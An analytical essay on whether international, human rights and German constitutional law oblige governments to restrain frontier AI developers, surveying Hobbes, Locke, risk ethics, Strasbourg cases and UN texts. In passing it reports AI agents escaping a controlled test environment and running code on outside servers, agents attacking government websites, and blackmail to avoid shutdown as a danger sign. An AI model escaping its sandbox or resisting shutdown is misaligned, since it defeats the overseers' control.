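# Whether governments must restrain dangerous private risk-taking, and the legal tools for restraining frontier AI developers

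## What it means to require a government to restrain private risk

Governments restrain private activities that endanger other people. They license nuclear plants, limit who may store explosives and close factories that poison rivers. Usually a legislature has given officials authority to act, and people argue about how the officials use it. A less familiar question is whether a government breaks the law when it leaves a dangerous private activity alone and, if it does, who could do anything about it.

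Advanced artificial intelligence has made that question practical. A handful of companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and some of their own executives have warned that the technology could kill on a vast scale or escape human control. In November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to stop them from building new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Florida and, separately, a group of eight states had already sued OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. All of these suits are against companies. No plaintiff in them asks a judge to order a government to do anything, even though Congress and the president have so far left safety largely to the companies.

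### Power, duty and enforcement

People debating AI regulation often conflate whether the state may act, whether it must act, and who can make it act. A government has a power to act when the law allows it to, and a duty to act when failing to do so would break the law. Enforcing that duty depends on whether some person or body can bring a claim and obtain an order.

An episode from June 2026 shows the difference between a power to restrain private risk and a duty to do so. The US government, citing national security, directed Anthropic to stop giving foreign governments, companies and individuals access to its models Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and Anthropic limited access on June 12, according to a newsletter from the law firm Cravath (2026). Officials evidently believed they had the power to do this, but nothing in the episode suggests that they would have broken any law by doing nothing.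 The order also reportedly followed an intervention by Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Whoever holds a bare power decides whether and when to use it, and whose advice to take. A duty removes the option of doing nothing, though it may leave the government free to choose how to act.

A duty can also exist when no one can enforce it. A treaty may bind a state that no court has jurisdiction over. Judges may also turn a claimant away because the claimant lacks standing, the personal stake a court requires before it will hear a case, or because they think the matter belongs to politicians. Tam Hunt sued OpenAI in 2025 to keep its products out of Hawaii until it could demonstrate its safety measures. Hunt recounts in Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that OpenAI asked for dismissal, arguing that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president.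 A government could make the same argument at least as naturally.

### How a few companies can threaten public order

From here on, "public order" means the conditions in which people live safely under working law and government, including both peace in the streets and the survival of the political order. Lawyers use the phrase more narrowly. In English criminal law, public order offences include riot and affray. Human rights treaties let states restrict some freedoms, such as assembly, to protect public order. In cross-border disputes, *ordre public* means principles so basic that a court will refuse to apply a foreign law that violates them. So a police statute that mentions "public order" does not necessarily give anyone authority over a data centre.

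Killing many people has usually taken an army, or at least a sizeable organisation. The worry is that frontier models could lower that requirement, either by giving a few people the skills to make a weapon or by acting destructively without instructions. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the San Francisco plaintiffs list cyberattacks and bioweapons among the dangers.

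Damage to infrastructure can also cause disorder. An attack that shuts down hospitals or water systems can stop ordinary life without many immediate deaths, and an attack on government systems weakens the government's ability to respond. AI agents have already attacked government websites. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports that dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed an open letter warning of threats from AI. The consumer group Public Citizen, one of the San Francisco plaintiffs, replied that these companies had fought meaningful regulation and were now crying for help.

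Another danger is private power that rivals the state's. It requires no accident or malfunction, and it grows if the technology works as its makers hope. Franklin Roosevelt told Congress in 1938, in the *Message to Congress on the Concentration of Economic Power*, that democracy is unsafe once the people let private power outgrow the state. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, complained in September 2026 that "a handful of men has almost unlimited power over AI" (quoted in Katanich, *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, counts AI companies themselves as a tier of risk in an essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He writes that they control large data centres and the best models, and could use their products to manipulate tens or hundreds of millions of users.

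Roosevelt's test is demanding, and the June order suggests that no AI company yet meets it, because Anthropic complied with the government's instruction. But safety testing, which might catch a model that helps with bioweapons, does little about a company that is too powerful.

### Protection as the purpose of government

The idea that a state owes its people protection is much older than AI or modern constitutional law. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651, published online by Renascence Editions) that without a government everyone has a right to everything, so no one is safe. People therefore submit to a sovereign for peace and defence, and they are obliged to obey only as long as the sovereign has the power to protect them. Because this condition concerns the sovereign's ability, it does not by itself settle whether people must obey a sovereign who could protect them but neglects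 to.

Hobbes did think such a sovereign would be doing wrong. The sovereign's office is to secure the safety of the people, which for Hobbes included the comforts they earn by lawful work as well as bare survival. But he held that the sovereign answers for this only to God, because a judge with power to punish the sovereign would be a new sovereign, who would need a judge in turn, and so on without end. Constitutional courts now review what legislatures do, and their states have not dissolved, so this regress cannot be as destructive as Hobbes believed. A milder form of the worry remains, because a court that orders a legislature to regulate has taken over part of the legislature's job.

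Some of Hobbes's lesser-known remarks bear on private risk. He holds that if a sovereign grants subjects a liberty that leaves the sovereign unable to provide for their safety, the grant is void. He warns that when a ruler settles for too little power, taking it back later looks like an injustice and stirs up resistance. He also calls a great number of corporations a disease of the state, because they are "lesser Commonwealths" inside a greater one. People who think governments should stay free to deal with AI companies could cite these remarks, though few of them would want Hobbes's remedy, an undivided sovereign with no legal limits.

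John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government*, available from Project Gutenberg, describes government as a trust. The people give power to a legislature for certain ends, chiefly their own preservation, and the legislature forfeits that power if it manifestly neglects or opposes those ends. Because neglect counts, a government can breach the trust by inaction as well as by oppression. Locke also thought that people set up laws to limit the power of every part and member of society, a description that covers rich companies as well as kings.

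This argument gives some support for requiring governments to restrain AI risk, but less than the quotations suggest. Locke's main case of an executive abandoning its charge is one where existing laws can no longer be carried out, which fits a government that ignores its own statutes better than one that never passed any. The passage in which he claims a right to prevent an evil, and not just to escape it, concerns tyranny. His remedy is for the people to replace the government, which is blunt and also slow, because he expected them to tolerate great mistakes and act only after a long train of abuses. That would help little against a disaster that might happen once and without much warning.

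Hobbes and Locke both give government a duty that no court enforces. Human rights law has since turned the idea into a legal duty, called a positive obligation, which requires a state to take steps to protect people, including from private parties.

### Risk without consent

A different argument begins with the person who creates the danger. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) describes a passenger in a taxi with two close family members. A bridge ahead is starting to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would decline.

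Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was not yet out when he wrote. The cases differ because nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model, billions of lives are at stake, and the taxi driver at least asks. Häggström thinks each difference makes the company's position worse. The point about stakes seems less clear, because a very useful model might save lives too, whereas five minutes in a taxi are worth almost nothing.

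Turning the intuition into a rule is difficult. Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm it takes to violate someone's rights. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive through a town where other people live. If only large probabilities count, there must be a threshold, and Nozick pointed out that a tradition that treats the theft of a penny as a violation has no obvious place to set one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk suggests that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations can override this right. It calls the problem of determining when they do the "exemption problem". *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) keeps the right but revises the idea of risk, so that the normalcy of a harm matters as well as its probability.

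Reciprocity may partly answer the exemption problem. One person may endanger a neighbour by driving because the neighbour may do the same, and both are better off. This reasoning fits frontier AI badly, since almost nobody exposed to the risk trains frontier models. Defenders of the companies can reply that the benefits are widely shared. The encyclopedia's version of reciprocity does allow people to exchange different kinds of risk and benefit, provided the whole system is equitable and works to each person's advantage. The disagreement is then about whether AI development is such a system.

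Small risks also add up. Suppose someone accepts a 2% chance of extinction from each release by any company. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98 to the power 35, or about 49%. Häggström makes this point about "a few dozen" releases. No single company controls the total risk, which is a reason to want someone to monitor it.

Häggström asks for collective consent through democratic means, with AI risk at the centre of an election and voters who understand it. He does not require every person to agree, since that would give everyone a veto and end large projects of any kind. In October 2025, more than 800 people made a similar demand in an open letter, according to TechSpot's *Over 800 public figures, including "AI godfathers" and Steve Wozniak*. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at almost everything, until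 there is strong public support for it and scientific consensus that it is safe. TechSpot also describes a poll of 2,000 US adults in which almost three quarters wanted robust regulation. Such a poll is evidence of what people would consent to, but it is not a collective decision.

Falling back from individual to collective consent changes what the argument can prove. If a democracy could authorise the risk, a legislature that understands the danger and lets the companies continue might claim to have authorised it. Häggström would presumably answer that silence is not consent. Even so, the argument most directly supports a duty to put the question to the public and decide it. A duty to stop the companies requires the further premise that the public would reject the risk, or that the danger is too great for any majority to accept on behalf of the rest.

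### Prevention and payment

Before harm occurs, an official can refuse a licence or a judge can forbid a release. Afterwards, a court can award damages or an agency can impose a fine. The prospect of damages or fines can also help prevent harm, because people who expect to pay for it tend to take more care. But payment depends on survivors who can sue, courts that still function and a defendant who can cover the full damages. Lawyers call a defendant who can't "judgment-proof". According to the complaint that Athrappully describes, Anthropic stated in a November 2026 securities filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

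Hobbes noticed another weakness of fines. A fine smaller than the gain from the offence works as a price, so the law in effect forbids the act only to people who cannot afford the fine.

Safety engineers distinguish removing a hazard, the stronger form of prevention, from guarding against it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a firm whose process uses flammable materials can replace them, or keep them and install fire extinguishers. Engineers prefer replacement because, as long as the hazard exists, some unforeseen event may set it off. The San Francisco plaintiffs want the AI counterpart of replacement, an order against building anything more capable than today's models, whereas testing and monitoring rules are closer to installing extinguishers.

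Prevention relies on forecasts, which can be wrong. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project examined whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but, as Häggström recounts, wrote that further work was highly desirable. The test went ahead, and we now know that ignition was impossible, so a regulator who had stopped the test for that reason would have been guarding against something that could not happen. Häggström replies that the people in charge did not know this at the time.

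The precautionary principle holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. It does not settle which measure a government should take, or how much it should give up for that measure.

### Four views of the duty and four kinds of tool

Opinions about whether governments must restrain frontier developers fall roughly into four groups. Some lawyers hold that international law already requires it, through positive obligations and due diligence, the duty to make the effort that a responsible state would make, whatever the result. Others look to national constitutions, above all Germany's, where judges have developed a protective duty (*Schutzpflicht*) but leave lawmakers to choose the means. A third group accepts that governments may act but denies that anyone can compel them to, so the remedy for inaction is the next election. The fourth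 group thinks restraint is the greater danger, because it might give the state too much control or, as the Trump administration has feared, cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Some of these positions are compatible, since someone could believe both that the United States is breaching an international duty and that no American court will say so.

The tools differ in who must act. The executive can use powers it already has, as it did in June 2026. A legislature can pass statutes for frontier developers, with or without a power to halt a model's training or release. Injured people can sue for damages. A claimant with standing, or a state's lawyers, can ask a judge for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it. In its complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General's office asks a court to end a "dangerous public nuisance", meaning an unreasonable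 interference with a right common to the public. A duty on the government applies mainly to executive powers and new statutes. Private claimants can sue even if the government does nothing, though they still need a judge who is willing to act.

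## The view that international law already requires states to act

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already requires states to regulate AI developers. They argue that this duty applies because AI might cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about whether it could. They base the duty on the right to life, which appears in the main human rights treaties and which they also regard as customary law, binding on states whatever treaties they have joined.

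In international law, the right to life binds states, not companies, so OpenAI cannot violate it. But states also have a positive obligation to protect people's lives, and Druzin and colleagues argue that this obligation extends to grave threats whose probability nobody can establish. On their view, if AI poses such a threat, a state that leaves its development unregulated is already breaking the law, even if nobody has died.

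Few lawyers would dispute the premise about companies. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) call on businesses to respect human rights but create no legal obligation. Lawyers also generally accept that states must protect people from private violence to some extent. The difficult part of the argument is uncertainty, where it depends on what courts and treaty bodies decided in a few cases.

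### Protection from a known attacker

The leading case on private violence is *Osman v. The United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1998. The Court hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union. A teacher named Paget-Lewis had become obsessed with a pupil and shot the boy's father dead. The family argued that the police had missed several chances to stop him.

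The Court held that authorities breach the right to life if they know, or ought to know, of "a real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person from someone else's crimes, and fail to take steps within their powers that might reasonably have averted it. The British government argued that claimants should have to prove something like gross negligence, but the judges rejected that standard as too rigid. The family still lost, because the judges found no decisive moment when the police should have known an attack was coming.

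English judges have read the test strictly. Deka Chambers' *Failure to remove claims* (2022) quotes Lord Phillips, then a senior appeal judge, who took "real and immediate" to mean a very high degree of risk. According to *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations*, when judges decide what a state "ought" to know, they are partly deciding how much it is reasonable to ask of the state and whether its failure to act caused the harm.

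Governments would struggle to claim that they did not know about the risks of AI. A 2023 White House strategic plan listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence among the remaining long-term risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a supposedly controlled environment, and it later said they had run code on dozens of servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, according to Katanich. But the *Osman* test covers identified people threatened by a known attacker, and nobody can name the victims of a future AI disaster. If *Osman* were the only test, the argument would probably fail.

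### Licensing and supervising dangerous activities

The Court treats inherently dangerous activities differently. In April 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul's Ümraniye district. The landslide that followed buried slum housing and killed 39 people, including nine relatives of a man named Öneryıldız. An expert report had warned of such an explosion almost two years earlier, and the city council had resisted efforts to make the site safe.

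In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that the duty to protect life applies to "any activity, whether public or not" that may endanger it, and especially to industrial activities. A state must regulate the licensing, setup, operation, security and supervision of a dangerous activity, and require those involved to take practical steps to protect anyone at risk. The Turkish government objected that, by this reasoning, just living near an airport or a nuclear power station might count as a violation. The court replied that the remoteness of a risk helps determine whether the state is responsible, but does not put the case outside the right to life.

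In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the Court extended the duty to natural hazards. Officials in a town prone to mudslides had not repaired a damaged protective dam or set up the warning system that a government agency had called for. Mudslides killed several people there in July 2000, and the Court found a breach even though no person had caused the danger. Druzin and colleagues infer that the duty would also cover an AI system acting outside anyone's control. The inference seems sound, since the rulings depend on the threat to life and on what officials knew about it.

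The later case of *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025) goes further in one respect. Residents of Campania complained about years of illegal dumping, burying and burning of hazardous waste on private land. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide to its environmental cases, they did not have to prove that the pollution had caused any particular illness. Italy was at fault because it had failed to assess the problem comprehensively, act against the dumping and tell people in time what they were exposed to. Someone suing over AI would similarly have to argue that a state must act against a private danger even though its effects are uncertain.

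Even so, officials in all three cases understood how the danger arose. Engineers know that rotting waste gives off methane. The mudslides came regularly in summer, and the Italian authorities had themselves identified the polluted municipalities. Officials were uncertain about when the harm would come or whom it would reach. By contrast, experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction at all. Druzin and colleagues describe the Strasbourg cases as covering potential threats that had yet to materialise. That is a fair statement of the duty, but it understates how much the authorities knew.

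Claims brought before anyone has died must also meet a threshold. According to the Court's guide, the risk to life must be serious, and "real and immediate" or, in climate cases, "real and imminent", where "imminent" means close in both space and time. A long-standing danger can still count as immediate. The danger in Istanbul had existed for at least two years before the explosion, but the judges considered it immediate because the tip had kept operating in the same conditions. A claimant could make a similar argument about AI companies that keep training more capable models after their agents have escaped from tests.

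### Threats that are foreseeable but uncertain

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2019) offers a looser standard. The Committee is a group of independent experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the comment is their interpretation of the Covenant's right to life. They wrote that states must protect life from "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including threats from private persons and entities, and that a state may violate the right even if nobody dies. A state must also take appropriate measures over companies based in its territory whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on lives abroad, they wrote. This duty is relevant to AI because a model trained in California can harm people anywhere.

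The same comment limits the duty to reasonable measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens. It endorses a precautionary approach, but in a passage on environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. Druzin and colleagues treat that passage as one application of the wider idea that rights must give people practical protection. They cite Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, who argued that states must address the causes of violations because intervening at the last minute is too late. This is a respectable way to read a treaty. However, the Committee has not defined "reasonably foreseeable", and this reading does not establish that a danger meets that standard when a substantial group of experts thinks it imaginary.

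*Billy v. Australia* (2022) is the closest the Committee has come to deciding the point. Daniel Billy and other Torres Strait Islanders complained that Australia was doing too little about climate change, which threatened to make their low-lying islands uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. Druzin and colleagues cite the case to show that a threat need not be imminent to count, but they do not mention that the islanders lost their right-to-life claim.

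Australia had argued that the harm was speculative, according to ESCR-Net's *Daniel Billy et al. vs. Australia (Torres Strait Islanders Petition)*. But Völkerrechtsblog explains that the Committee found no violation of the right to life because Australia was already taking adaptation measures and the Committee thought the remaining years could allow for more, including relocating the islanders. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Billy et al v Australia (3624/2019) Views of 21 July 2022* lists adverse findings only on articles 17 and 27 of the covenant, which protect private and family life and the culture of minorities. The Committee asked Australia to compensate the islanders. It also warned that climate change may expose people to violations of the right to life if countries do not make robust efforts, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Daniel Billy and others v Australia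 (Torres Strait Islanders Petition)*.

*Billy* therefore supports the argument less than its proponents suggest, but doesn't defeat it. A government could cite the decision to claim that there is still time to deal with AI. That claim is weaker the sooner the danger might arrive, and it assumes that the government is acting in the meantime, as Australia was. The government couldn't rely on relocation either, because people would have nowhere safe to go if the danger threatened everyone.

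### What the duty would demand

If the duty exists, a state would first have to assess the risks of AI development and keep doing so as the technology changes. It would then need laws that deter people from endangering life, backed by criminal penalties where appropriate, and a system for licensing and supervising developers. Druzin and colleagues take these requirements from the Strasbourg cases and leave the details to others.

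Some of the requirements apply easily to AI. The rules on "security" in *Öneryıldız* would cover protecting a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, from theft. The Court also requires procedures for identifying shortcomings in a dangerous activity and errors by those in charge, and mandatory reporting of AI incidents would be one such procedure. The public's right to information about the risks it faces is hard to reconcile with letting companies decide what to publish about their tests.

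When people die, the state must investigate promptly and on its own initiative, and hold those responsible to account. In the Istanbul case, investigators acted quickly, but a criminal court gave two mayors suspended fines equivalent to about €9.70 each for negligence in their duties. The European judges called the fines derisory and found a separate breach. Druzin and colleagues concede that an investigation may be moot if an AI system has ended humanity, but say it would matter after a smaller attack. They also think developers who go ahead despite a grave risk they cannot predict should bear more responsibility for the result.

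The duty would not by itself require a ban, because it requires states to exercise due diligence, not to guarantee safety. Druzin and colleagues also discuss a stronger rule, under which developers would have to prove a model safe before putting it on the market. They acknowledge that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks sufficient international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute over pulp mills.

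### Harm to other states

Like human rights law, the older body of law that protects states from one another can require a government to control private companies. Its founding case is the *Trail Smelter* arbitration. The United States complained about sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, which was drifting across the border and damaging land in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state's territory. It held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and set controls on the smelter's emissions.

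The tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury, which would be hard to provide for an AI disaster that has not happened. Later decisions moved towards prevention. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held, in a case about mines in the Corfu Channel, that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. The court later said in the pulp mills case that prevention requires due diligence, which means a state must use all the means at its disposal to stop activities under its jurisdiction from doing significant environmental damage to another state.

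The law of the sea has the closest parallel to the uncertainty about AI. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised on the duties of states that sponsor deep-sea mining contractors. As Druzin and colleagues recount, it held that due diligence applies even when the scientific evidence is insufficient, provided there are "plausible indications of potential risks". An escaped AI agent, or a company's own warning in a securities filing, would seem to count as such an indication. In the *MOX Plant* case of 2001, about a British nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea, the tribunal ordered Ireland and the United Kingdom to cooperate by exchanging information about the risks. A similar order about frontier models would be modest but useful.

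The International Court of Justice advised in its climate opinion of 23 July 2025 that customary law obliges every state to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system, in addition to whatever the climate treaties require. It considered this standard stringent. It also said that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory measures needed to limit emissions by companies under its jurisdiction. This part of the opinion is the most useful for arguing that the United States owes other countries a duty to supervise its AI developers.

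An advisory opinion does not bind states, although its account of existing law carries great weight. A more serious problem is that the judges were describing a duty to protect the environment, and a cyberattack on a foreign hospital is not environmental damage. The *Corfu Channel* principle does not depend on pollution and might cover such an attack, but it concerns what a state knowingly allows. An American government that permits AI development knows about the training, but it is debatable whether it knows of the harm in the sense the principle requires.

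### Requests from the United Nations and a European treaty

Türk, the UN human rights chief, addressed the Human Rights Council, a body of states distinct from the expert Committee, on 7 September 2026. He asked countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains to agree on red lines. According to Katanich, Türk also called for independent verification and "cast-iron guarantees" of safety and security, and said he would write to AI companies urging them to reduce the risks within their control. He considers an AI too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off.

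Including the supply chain means more governments might have to act, since few countries host a frontier developer but more make chips or chipmaking machines. Still, Türk was making a request, and the Council cannot bind states, as The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) points out. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures had asked governments to agree on binding red lines by the end of 2026, and no such agreement existed when Türk spoke.

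Sancin (2024), in *Agora*, describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law as the first legally binding international treaty regulating AI. Parties must identify, assess and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16(4) also requires them to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that they themselves judge incompatible with those values, but it does not require them to impose one.

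The treaty has large gaps in its coverage of frontier developers. Each party must apply the treaty's detailed obligations to public authorities and companies acting for them, but may choose "other appropriate measures" for other companies. Research and development on systems not yet available for use mostly falls outside the treaty, as do activities that protect national security. Training a new model could therefore be exempt until the developer begins tests that might interfere with people's rights.

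The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. It takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it binds only those that have ratified it. Druzin and colleagues complain that it does not specifically address existential risk. Their opponents can argue that when states wrote binding rules for AI, they left out the duty that Druzin and colleagues believe states already had. The best reply is that the convention supplements the right to life and cannot reduce what that right already requires.

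### From the environment to AI

Most of the legal authorities that apply the precautionary principle to uncertain dangers come from environmental law. Druzin and colleagues point out that the principle has spread to public health, chemicals and biotechnology, and that environmental law was meant from the start to protect people. They infer a general principle that covers any serious and irreversible threat, though their footnotes record substantial disagreement. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applied only to the environment. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court or tribunal had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law.

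Those statements are old, and international courts have since become more receptive to the precautionary principle. In its 2024 climate opinion, the law of the sea tribunal stated that states must apply the precautionary approach when regulating marine pollution from greenhouse gases. But the newer rulings are also environmental, so they strengthen the principle without showing that it applies outside environmental law. In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the Strasbourg court did rely on precaution in a case about industrial risks, but the case concerned the right to private and family life, which a claimant can invoke without showing a danger of death.

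Climate cases also rest on agreed science. The European Court of Human Rights relied on the findings of the UN's climate panel when it ruled against Switzerland in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024). There is no comparable scientific agreement about AI yet. A UN scientific panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, found that AI capabilities are outpacing the understanding needed to govern them. That finding better supports requiring states to investigate the danger than requiring them to accept that it exists.

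Druzin and colleagues may have made their case harder to prove than necessary by concentrating on extinction. Biologists already know how epidemics kill, and a government could test how much a model would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. A lawyer arguing from that danger could rely on the ordinary cases about dangerous activities, with little need for the precautionary principle. The resulting duty would cover fewer dangers, but many of the safeguards it required would also protect against the others.

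### How much choice states keep

A state that accepts the duty still chooses how to fulfil it. In *Öneryıldız* the Court declined to replace the local authorities' view of the best policy with its own, and it allows governments particular latitude in difficult technical fields. In *Brincat v. Malta* (2014), a case about workers exposed to asbestos, it accepted in principle that a state may fulfil the duty through practical measures without specific legislation.

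Turkey lost despite this latitude because the remedy was obvious. A gas-extraction system would have been affordable, and Turkish regulations already required one. The nearest equivalents for AI are probably testing before release, incident reporting and security against theft. A court could reasonably find fault with a government that required none of them. But a halt to training would cost a great deal, and experts disagree about whether it is needed, so judges would probably leave that choice to the government.

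The United States could also cite its June 2026 order to Anthropic as evidence that it acts when it sees a danger. That one intervention may not be enough, because the Court in the Campania case expected a timely response that was also systematic, coordinated and comprehensive. An occasional order to a single company lacks the last three qualities.

Governments might object that restraint by one country achieves nothing if developers elsewhere continue. The European Court of Human Rights has not accepted this argument about climate change, because it considers that each state bears its own share of responsibility. The objection is stronger for a country with one minor developer than for the United States, whose companies lead the field.

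### Enforcing the duty against the United States

Most frontier developers are American, and the United States is not subject to the European Court of Human Rights. A claim in that court would have to be against a European state, such as the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. People living outside that state mostly could not bring one. In 2024 the Court rejected an attempt by six young Portuguese to hold 32 other countries responsible for the effects of their emissions in Portugal. The judges accepted that climate change is an existential problem for humankind, but refused to extend the reach of the European Convention on Human Rights beyond its existing limits. They left open the question of more localised harm across a border, but a worldwide AI catastrophe would not be localised.

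The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in June 1992, but it has not joined the protocol that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. Nobody could therefore bring a petition like Daniel Billy's against it. A claimant also could not simply rely on the covenant in an American court, because the United States declared on ratification that the covenant's substantive provisions were not "self-executing". Judges do not enforce such provisions unless Congress has passed legislation to give them effect.

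Another state that has accepted the Committee's power to hear claims between states could complain, because the United States has accepted it too. Governments have left that procedure unused for decades, and it leads to conciliation rather than a binding judgment. The International Court of Justice can bind states, but only those that consent to its jurisdiction, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. A state suing the United States over AI would need another treaty that gives the court jurisdiction.

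The American government also disputes what the covenant means. While the Committee was drafting its general comment in 2017, the government objected to the passages on duties towards people abroad and on the conduct of private parties, the two points on which a claim about frontier AI would most depend. The Committee adopted its wording anyway. It can still question American officials about AI when it reviews the country's periodic reports, but the government is free to ignore the recommendations it then issues.

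## The view that constitutions demand protection but let lawmakers choose the means

The Human Rights Committee cannot compel the American government to act, but a national court can give orders to its own government if the constitution imposes a duty the court can enforce. German judges have developed such a duty further than most. They hold that the state must protect life against private threats, that parliament and the government decide how, and that courts should step in only when the protection is plainly too weak. On this view, a government that ignored frontier AI altogether would break the law, but light regulation might be enough.

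### Where the German duty comes from

Article 2(2) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, gives everyone a right to life and physical integrity, which on its face limits what the state itself may do. The Basic Law does not expressly require the state to protect people from dangerous companies, but the Federal Constitutional Court reads the article as also requiring the state to act when someone else threatens life. The court first did so in 1975, when it struck down a law permitting abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy. A legal text from Heidelberg University lists terrorist attacks and nuclear danger as later applications. According to the text, the duty is preventive because no later remedy can repair the violation once the person who holds the right is dead.

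In that first case the majority left parliament little choice, telling it to use the criminal law if nothing else would protect the fetus well enough. Two judges dissented, arguing that the majority was turning rights meant to guard freedom into a reason for restricting it. An AI company facing a court-ordered restriction could make the same objection, and this objection may help explain why the Court has been more cautious in cases about technology.

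Anyone affected by a breach of the duty can lodge a constitutional complaint, because the breach also violates the right to life. The Federal Constitutional Court confirmed this in its main ruling on climate change, the *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*. The duty applies before any harm occurs, regardless of who causes the danger. The court compared it with the European Court of Human Rights' rulings on dangerous activities, including *Öneryıldız*, and found no indication that those rulings offered wider protection.

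### How little is too little

In September 1977 left-wing terrorists kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the head of the West German employers' federation, and murdered his escorts. They threatened to kill him unless the authorities freed eleven named prisoners and let them leave the country. Schleyer's son asked the Constitutional Court to order the government to comply. The judges heard the case on 15 October and refused his request the next day.

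The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 October 1977* describes the duty to protect life as comprehensive and especially serious, but leaves the choice of means to the government. The judges accepted that only one measure is permissible if nothing else would protect life effectively. They found that this exception did not apply to Schleyer, a kidnapping victim whose captors killed him within days of the judgment. They reasoned that the state had to protect all citizens as a group as well as him, and that terrorists could predict the state's response if constitutional law fixed it in advance.

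The point about predictability is weak for AI, because developers who know the rules in advance can follow them. The point about other citizens applies better. Someone defending a government that declined to halt AI training could argue that a halt would also lead to deaths, for example by delaying new medicines, and that judges are badly placed to weigh those deaths against the ones a halt might prevent.

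German lawyers call the state's duty to provide a minimum of protection the *Untermaßverbot*, roughly a ban on doing too little. It mirrors the more familiar rule that the state may not restrict freedom more than necessary. In a second abortion judgment, in 1993, the Federal Constitutional Court required protection that was adequate and effective and rested on careful fact-finding. Its usual test, repeated in the climate order, is easier for governments to satisfy. The Court finds a breach if the state has taken no precautions, if its measures are "manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate", or if they fall significantly short of the goal. A complainant who shows only that better protection was available will therefore lose.

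The state's duty to protect also has an upper limit, because the people it restrains have rights too. Calliess, writing on the German case law, argues that judges can determine a right's scope only by weighing everyone's interests in what he calls a "multipolar" proportionality test. An AI developer could invoke its freedom to do business and, for some of its work, freedom of research. Parliament can choose any measure between the least protection the public can demand and the most restriction the developer must tolerate, and that range may be wide.

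### A reactor that parliament had allowed

In December 1972 officials granted the first construction permit for a fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A fast breeder is designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses, and the fuel includes plutonium. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. An administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such reactors, and the question went to the Constitutional Court.

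The Federal Constitutional Court agreed in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) that allowing nuclear energy was too important a decision for officials to make alone. Only parliament could make it, and it had done so by passing the Atomic Energy Act. Parliament bore political responsibility for the consequences, but it did not also have to declare that it accepted the particular risks of a breeder reactor.

The Act allowed a licence only if the applicant had taken every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The Court compared this with two weaker standards. A statute that refers to generally recognised technical rules lets officials follow what most engineers already do, but it lags behind new technology. One that refers to the state of the art keeps up better, but officials and courts find the facts harder to establish. Because the Act tied precautions to scientific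 knowledge, the Court concluded that the authorities must refuse a licence if scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers cannot yet provide it.

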